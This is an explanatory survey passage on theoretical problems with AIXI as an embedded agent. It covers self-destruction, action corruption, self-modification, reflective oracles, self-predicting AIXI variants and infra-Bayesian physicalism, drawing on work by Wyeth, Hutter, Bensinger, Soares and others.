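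Xia has two more drastic proposals. One is to delete every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after a sign of imminent death. Bensinger answers that someone would have to list in advance every sequence of camera pixels that precedes a death. The other is to put AIXI in a simulated hell before it gets its body, so that it expects to return there if the body is destroyed. Bensinger objects that such a large false belief would affect AIXI's other beliefs, and that if it didn't, AIXI's own tests would eventually expose it.

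Xia's best suggestion is for engineers to hold a magnet to one of AIXI's fuses in a controlled setting and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. This uses no penalties, and the slowdown is a real effect of the magnet, so the lesson remains true after the engineers leave.

### Tampering as evidence

Hutter's defence also relies on what AIXI can observe of its body. According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the 2025 papers, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because people believed in immaterial souls for much of history and mostly got along fine. Wyeth suggests that evolution partly solved the problem for people by giving them pain. This weakens the comparison, because AIXI would have pain only if its designers supplied it.

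Another account of a conversation with Hutter describes how AIXI could learn about its body. Just as a person writing can see their hand and pen, AIXI could watch its arm through its camera and build a model of its hardware. The account says this may not extend to the part that produces and stores the actions. That part is the processor, which is where the physics program went wrong.

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI can learn that it can be destroyed or damaged. They then found that they had different rules in mind for how AIXI should continue after actions it would never have chosen. Such actions can result from action corruption, which is interference that makes an agent's body carry out a different action from the one its policy chose. For example, AIXI might choose to move its arm left, but an electrode in its processor makes the arm move right. The definition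 of AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward doesn't settle what it should do after that.

One rule is to take the recorded actions at face value. AIXI then acts as if an incompetent friend had been playing its video game and just handed over the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game, so AIXI learns nothing about electrodes.

Wyeth proposes a variant that ignores the recorded actions and recomputes what it would have done. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with some fixed way of breaking ties. From the percepts alone, the variant works out in turn

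$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

and uses these actions as its history. It now has a history in which it chose left and saw the arm go right. If this happens only when current flows through the electrode, the simplest explanation is a physical one, that currents in that part of the machine change what the arm does. After enough such lessons, AIXI should expect an anvil on the processor to corrupt its actions permanently, perhaps with zero reward forever.

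Wyeth proves an equivalence behind this idea. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and let $f$ give the probability that the body carries out action $a'$ when the policy chose $a$. Let $\mu_f$ be the environment that results from treating this corruption as part of the world's rules. Write $\mu^\pi$ for the probabilities of histories when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ for Wyeth's variant with its actions corrupted. Then

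$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi}\big(a^*_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}\big)$$

The corrupted variant in the real world receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in a world whose rules include the corruption. The two therefore have the same expected reward. If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI can learn about it as it learns about anything else.

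The theorem assumes that the variant still remembers its percepts and recomputes its choices correctly, so it doesn't cover damage to the variant's memory or reasoning. It also doesn't prove that the variant avoids the anvil. Wyeth argues informally that, for the variant to do so, the engineers must first tamper with the processor in harmless ways while the agent can see what its body does. The effects of the tampering must also be simple to describe for an agent that already knows some physics.

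Bensinger raised an objection in 2014 that applies to the step from electrodes to anvils. Some human dualists think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it, and AIXI might likewise expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy once its clumsy body is gone. After the tampering, however, simplicity counts against this hypothesis, because a program in which increasing damage corrupts actions more and more, but total damage restores perfect control, needs an extra rule for the exception. The harmless lessons thus provide a reason, which the physics program lacked, to make the arm's wire depend on the processor.

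### The worry that AIXI would think its actions do nothing

Paul Christiano had already raised the opposite worry in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011). An agent that learned enough physics might conclude that its choices have no effect on the world and begin to behave erratically.

Christiano imagines an agent A, an approximation of AIXI that runs on a computer in an indestructible box. One wire carries A's inputs and another its outputs. The universe has simple laws and a simple starting state, which A can infer, and it takes a further 10,000 bits to specify the signals on the wires. Two models predict A's inputs perfectly:

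- **Model 1:** A's choices set the signal on the output wire, and everything else follows physics.
- **Model 2:** Everything follows physics, including the computer that runs A, and the model ignores A's choices.

Model 2 doesn't specify how A controls the output wire, so it is about 10,000 bits shorter and gets about $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight. But it predicts the same reward whatever A does, so it gives A no reason to choose one action over another. Christiano expects A's behaviour to depend instead on strange models of intermediate length. In one such model, A's choices might have no effect unless A outputs a particular string of bits, which brings a large reward. A would try that string, find that nothing happened, and move on to the next.

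Wyeth replies that Hutter's AIXI receives its actions as a free input. As long as its body does what it chose, Wyeth argues, AIXI's choices explain the movements perfectly, and more simply than any physical account. This argument is incomplete because Model 1 also receives the actions for free and still has to specify which wire they control. Wyeth argues more convincingly elsewhere that physics will rarely predict AIXI's choices exactly. No program can compute the ideal AIXI's choices, so Model 2 isn't available to it. An approximation with only a partial view of its own processor would have to guess at its choices. A version of Model 2 that relies on guesses loses about one bit on each two-way choice whose result shows up in the percepts, so Model 1 would overtake it after about 10,000 such choices. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on an agent that can predict its own computer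 almost perfectly.

Christiano considers a related solution, in which A never accepts Model 2 because it lacks the time to check what its own computer will do. But he thinks that relying on an AI's failure to realise something is fragile, and that A may lose this protection if it can watch the hardware that drives the output wire. Wyeth welcomes the same discovery when the agent makes it through tampering, because the agent then learns that its control depends on its hardware without concluding that it has no control.

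Wyeth also expects the strange models to cancel out. One commenter on Christiano's essay argues that they would, because for every model in which some string brings a reward, there is an equally simple model in which it brings a penalty. Christiano considers it "outlandishly unlikely" that all such models cancel. The commenter's argument works only if the universal machine gives both models in each pair programs of equal length, which the definition of the universal distribution doesn't guarantee.

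## Self-modification, embedded agency and the attempts at repair

Changes to an agent's hardware can improve its reasoning as well as damage it. Bensinger's third symptom, non-self-improvement, is that a Cartesian agent won't upgrade itself intelligently. Such an agent may learn in detail how its computer works, but it won't see how a faster processor would help it think, because none of its hypotheses place its reasoning in that computer. For the same reason, it won't realise that its thinking will stop when its battery runs out.

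In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes rewarding AIXI whenever it starts on something that looks like an upgrade. Bensinger raises the same objection he raises to penalties for dangerous acts, that AIXItl would only learn what makes people press a button. It wouldn't understand that an upgrade changes its later actions, so it would have no reason to prefer a real upgrade to a fake one.

The anonymous AIXI specialist replies that AIXI can learn about changes to its body as it learns about anything else. Suppose that from cycle 718 on, action 1 has the effect that action 2 used to have. AIXI chooses action 1, sees the wrong arm stretch out, and learns the new rule. Any computable change to what its actions do, or to what its sensors report, is another environment in its hypothesis class, and no agent could make sense of an uncomputable change. A chip that runs AIXI needs no upgrade, because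 it already computes an uncomputable function, and AIXI can learn to improve the rest of the robot.

This answers the charge for AIXI itself, since no new processor could improve its choices by its own standard. But AIXItl would choose better with a larger $l$ or $t$. Such an upgrade changes which actions the agent chooses but not the effects of those actions. In the closest hypothesis in the class, the body starts to ignore the agent's output and follows some better program instead. One critic in the 2014 discussion conceded that AIXI considers such hypotheses, but saw no reason why it would find them likely or use them to modify itself correctly.

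### Two games against a fixed program

Soares designed the Precommitment game in 2014 as a case in which an agent has to change its own program to win. It takes place in Botworld, a toy universe laid out as a grid, where each robot carries a small computer whose memory registers other robots can read. The player's robot starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, waits in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and shields that rule out robbery. The player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold after five steps. The winning line of play goes like this:

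1. The robot moves to the right cell.
2. It arranges its first eight registers so that they commit it to a trade, and Omega inspects them.
3. The robot drops its $1 cargo and Omega drops its $100 cargo.
4. The robot picks up the $100 cargo.
5. It carries the cargo home.

Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, and it would rather turn away an honest partner than trade with a cheat, so it accepts only one arrangement of the eight registers. These must visibly contain the command to drop the cargo, a loop that waits for the next step, a short routine that issues the command, and a second waiting loop. After the second loop ends, the robot may run any code from its other registers.

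A short hard-coded program wins this game, but AIXItl never does, no matter how large it is or how many times it plays. Omega's decision depends on the registers that hold the robot's program, but AIXItl controls only the output register and runs the same program at every step. Soares grants that an AIXItl outside Botworld could win by choosing which program to install in the robot. The problem arises when the robot itself runs AIXItl. Hutter's result that AIXItl is superior to every other agent with the same limits on length and time therefore doesn't extend to agents that are physically part of the game.

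Connecting AIXItl's output to its own registers would give it the control it lacks over its own program, but Hutter's theorems wouldn't cover the new agent. Soares points out that once an agent chooses its next program, nobody can even be sure that program will still have a model of its environment.

The Heating Up game, with its box of ten prizes and its thermometer, involves no mind-reading opponent. In Soares's 2015 version, the agent can open the box only by reversing a hash, a calculation designed to be very hard to undo. To score an agent on this game, one must judge what it could have done, such as whether it could have reversed the hash without overheating. But a deterministic machine in a deterministic world only ever does one thing. In Hutter's setup, one can easily find out what would have happened by running the environment program again with a different action. In Heating Up,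 the action comes from inside the environment, and Soares knew of no agreed way to define what would have happened instead.

Wyeth replies that such situations almost never arise. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no code for an opponent to read, and the Precommitment game exposes only AIXItl, one approximation among many. People would do no better if a doctor would cure them only when a brain scan showed some exact pattern. They would fail for most patterns, and could at best try to think certain kinds of thoughts. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability, with a fixed core that chooses which computations to run in a mental workspace and observes the results. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) similarly argues that an approximation that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn which ones make it hot. One without that control faces an unfair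 test, though it can still learn to predict that it will overheat.

A workspace that included the first eight registers would probably be enough to win the Precommitment game. The core would have to give up control while the committed routine ran, but it could learn to treat this as a step on which its output has no effect. However, accepting this repair means conceding much of Soares's point, because the repair turns part of the agent's own computation into something the agent can act on.

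Wyeth agrees with the critics that the original AIXI doesn't cover self-improvement, since an optimal agent doesn't need to improve. Wyeth suspects that self-improvement is better seen as a way for a weak approximation of AIXI to become stronger. Wyeth would like to prove that direct approximations can't improve themselves, which would be good news for anyone who, like Wyeth, wants to delay self-improving AI.

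### Agents smaller than their world

Bensinger's essays centred on the bridge between an agent's data and its hardware. In a comment on them, Yudkowsky listed other open questions, including how to use a map that is smaller than the territory and how an agent that consists of parts can modify itself. These questions moved to the centre in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who were then both MIRI researchers. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on, and they sort Emmy's difficulties into four groups:

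- **Decision theory.** Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results. Emmy's actions are events within her world, so she has no such function to maximise.
- **Embedded world-models.** Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold an exact model of it in her head. Naturalized induction is one item in this group.
- **Robust delegation.** Emmy may build a more capable successor, or turn herself into one, and she wants it to pursue her goals even though she can't predict what it will do.
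- **Subsystem alignment.** Emmy consists of parts, and some of them may work against the rest.

Demski and Garrabrant's best-known example shows how self-knowledge can lead an agent to make a worse choice. An agent that knows its own source code can take either $5 or $10, and it decides by looking for proofs about what it would get in each case. Suppose it finds a proof that it will take the $5. Then the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in logic, because any if-statement with a false first half is true. The $5 now looks better, so the agent takes it, which makes the proof correct. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, to show that an agent designed this way can find such a proof.

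The new emphasis strengthened the objection, because AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class, whereas the complaint about missing bridges was only partly right.

Wyeth objects that MIRI set a very demanding standard, because a full theory of embedded agency would have to cover how to use limited computing power well, which comes close to a theory of how to design superintelligence. Wyeth therefore asks an easier question, how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act, but admits that the answer could be a "theory of nothing", because any agent in a computationally limited universe is also limited. Most repairs to AIXI nevertheless address this easier question.

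### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015 to let an agent include itself among its hypotheses. It answers whether a machine $T$, given input $x$, prints 1 with probability greater than $p$, even when $T$ can consult the same oracle.

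Suppose a machine $T$ queries the oracle about whether $T$ itself will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, $T$ prints 0, and if it always answers no, $T$ prints 1, so either fixed answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the query's threshold $p$, which is 1/2 here. If it answers yes half the time, $T$ prints 1 half the time, so the true probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can satisfy all such conditions at once.

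To put AIXI in its own hypothesis class, replace the ordinary programs in its mixture with machines that can consult the oracle. The agent can then choose between two actions with a single question. If their expected values are $V_0$ and $V_1$, both between 0 and 1, build a machine that prints 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + V_1 - V_0)$$

and ask whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes if action 1 is better and no if action 0 is better. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, which does no harm. The agent is now itself a machine with access to the oracle, so a world that contains it, or several copies of it, is one of the hypotheses. Bensinger's two identical AIXIs, which could never fully understand each other, can now learn to predict each other correctly.

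Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They also point out the practical advantage that an ordinary randomised program can converge on the agent's choices, which no one has shown for AIXI. This follows because Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

But this reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement. Every agent in the world has to use the same oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as a kind of "precomputed consistency". A real computer has no oracle, so a practical approximation would probably fall outside its own hypothesis class again. The first reflective version of AIXI could represent other agents like itself, but it treated its own actions as a free input to the environment and didn't predict them.

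### Predicting one's own actions

Several newer agents drop the free input. They differ in how they predict their own actions and in how far ahead they plan:

| Agent | Treatment of its own actions | Oracle | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Free input | None | All future steps |
| Reflective AIXI | Free input | Reflective | All future steps |
| Self-AIXI | Predicts them separately from the environment | Optional | One step |
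| Joint AIXI | Predicts them together with its percepts | None | All future steps |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Predicts them together with its percepts | Reflective | One step |

Joint AIXI is the most direct repair, since it simply applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Critics had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis and supplied one. If $h$ is the history and $a$ the new action, the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ becomes

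$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent's own choice therefore counts as evidence about the world it is in, as in evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken.

The weakness appears in one of the simplest possible worlds, which copies each action, 0 or 1, back to the agent as its next percept. This world has a fixed weight in AIXI's mixture, so the probability AIXI gives to the percepts never falls below that weight. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero. Joint AIXI repeatedly doubts that the next percept will match the action it has just taken.

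They also found that the problem can be partly fixed by rescaling the predictions at each step so that the probabilities of all possible next symbols add up to 1. The rescaled version learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Since rescaling fixes the copying case, the lost probability there must have gone to the possibility that the data stop, not to the wrong percept.

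The bad sequence of actions is uncomputable, and in the proof an adversary can choose it. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence by its own choices, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. It is also unknown whether the remedy works in environments that involve chance, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

Self-reflective AIXI adds a reflective oracle, which brings the agent's actions within its hypothesis class and removes the need to treat them as adversarial. Wyeth also has it plan only one step ahead. It picks the action with the highest expected reward and, for every later step, predicts what it will do instead of assuming that it will choose best:

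$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h, a\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the joint mixture and $\gamma_i$ is the weight on the reward at step $i$. A robot cleaning up a nuclear site might enter rooms where radiation flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Wyeth says that AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. The self-reflective agent can learn that it behaves badly there and stay out, but it can't handle every kind of action corruption. If something always swaps two actions, the self-reflective agent still selects the one it wants and gets the other, whereas the variant that recomputes its own choices would learn to select the opposite one.

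An agent that no longer assumes it will control its future actions can miss good plans. In an example Wyeth calls "Sink or swim", an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself drown. AIXI would plan to jump in and then swim. The self-reflective agent has never jumped, so it may doubt that it would swim, stay on the beach, and never find out whether it would have.

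Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves this. Under the proposed theorem, the agent's behaviour is close to optimal if, for a small enough $\delta$, it gives probability of at least $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that it is this very agent in the true, deterministic environment. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated and has since marked it "currently broken" because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it never takes. In Sink or swim, for example, if the agent's policy is never to jump, the trusted hypothesis predicts that it won't. To evaluate a jump, the agent has to suppose that it jumps, which rules out that hypothesis and leaves only the remaining $\delta$ of its belief, whose predictions don't improve as $\delta$ gets smaller.

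Meulemans and colleagues prove a related negative result for agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead. For some choice of universal machine and some computable environment, such an agent never settles on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. The result covers Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. It also disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the condition they needed for convergence holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes. Agents that plan further ahead as time passes do converge on behaviour that is nearly the best by their own beliefs.

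Those beliefs can still be badly wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent may refuse to explore because it believes that some untried action leads to disaster. An agent that treats its actions as evidence may see any departure from its habits as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues show that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best.

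Their framework introduces a different oracle, which answers questions about the agent's own mixture, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than $p$. The mixture ranges over machines that use the same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, which may assign the missing probability of a stalled machine to either output, the new oracle leaves it missing, as Solomonoff induction does. But all agents have to share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

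Their agents also cooperate with copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The agent is uncertain which program it is, so it does not need to work out what would happen if a known program acted differently. But Wyeth asks what happens when an agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its choice. The other actions still have positive probability, so conditioning on them does not require dividing by zero, but the agent evaluates them using hypotheses it considers very unlikely.

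None of this shows how to build an agent that can improve itself safely. Meulemans and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can change its own decision algorithm or goals and still remain aligned with the goals of its earlier version.

### Starting from a different framework

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in removing the boundary in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme model, the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can overwrite those bits like any others. Death, damage and upgrades then need no special treatment. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence. Soares notes that it also requires the designer to supply a probability distribution that already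 expresses our beliefs about the environment, and finding that distribution is the open problem of naturalized induction.

The main proposed replacement is Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), which Kosoy presents as a formal theory of naturalized induction. In infra-Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. This suits an agent too small to model everything. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

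The second half refers to what the hypotheses describe, which is both the physical state of the world and the results of computations, including those the agent can't carry out. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a computation if its physical state depends on the result. The agent knows its own source code, so it can locate itself by finding where the world runs that code and on which inputs. If an anvil destroys the processor, the hypothesis represents this as the world no longer running the code on new inputs. Bensinger wanted bridges that an agent could learn from evidence, whereas Kosoy derives them from the physical hypothesis, so they need no prior of their own.

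The theory requires an agent to base its preferences on which computations the world runs, and never to regard an extra computation as making things worse. Many people would reject that if the computation amounted to suffering. Wyeth finds the wider infra-Bayesian programme more promising than other approaches to limited computing power, but suspects that it works by inventing particular algorithms with provably good properties. A superintelligence might have found better algorithms, so the theory might describe only the systems that people build with it.
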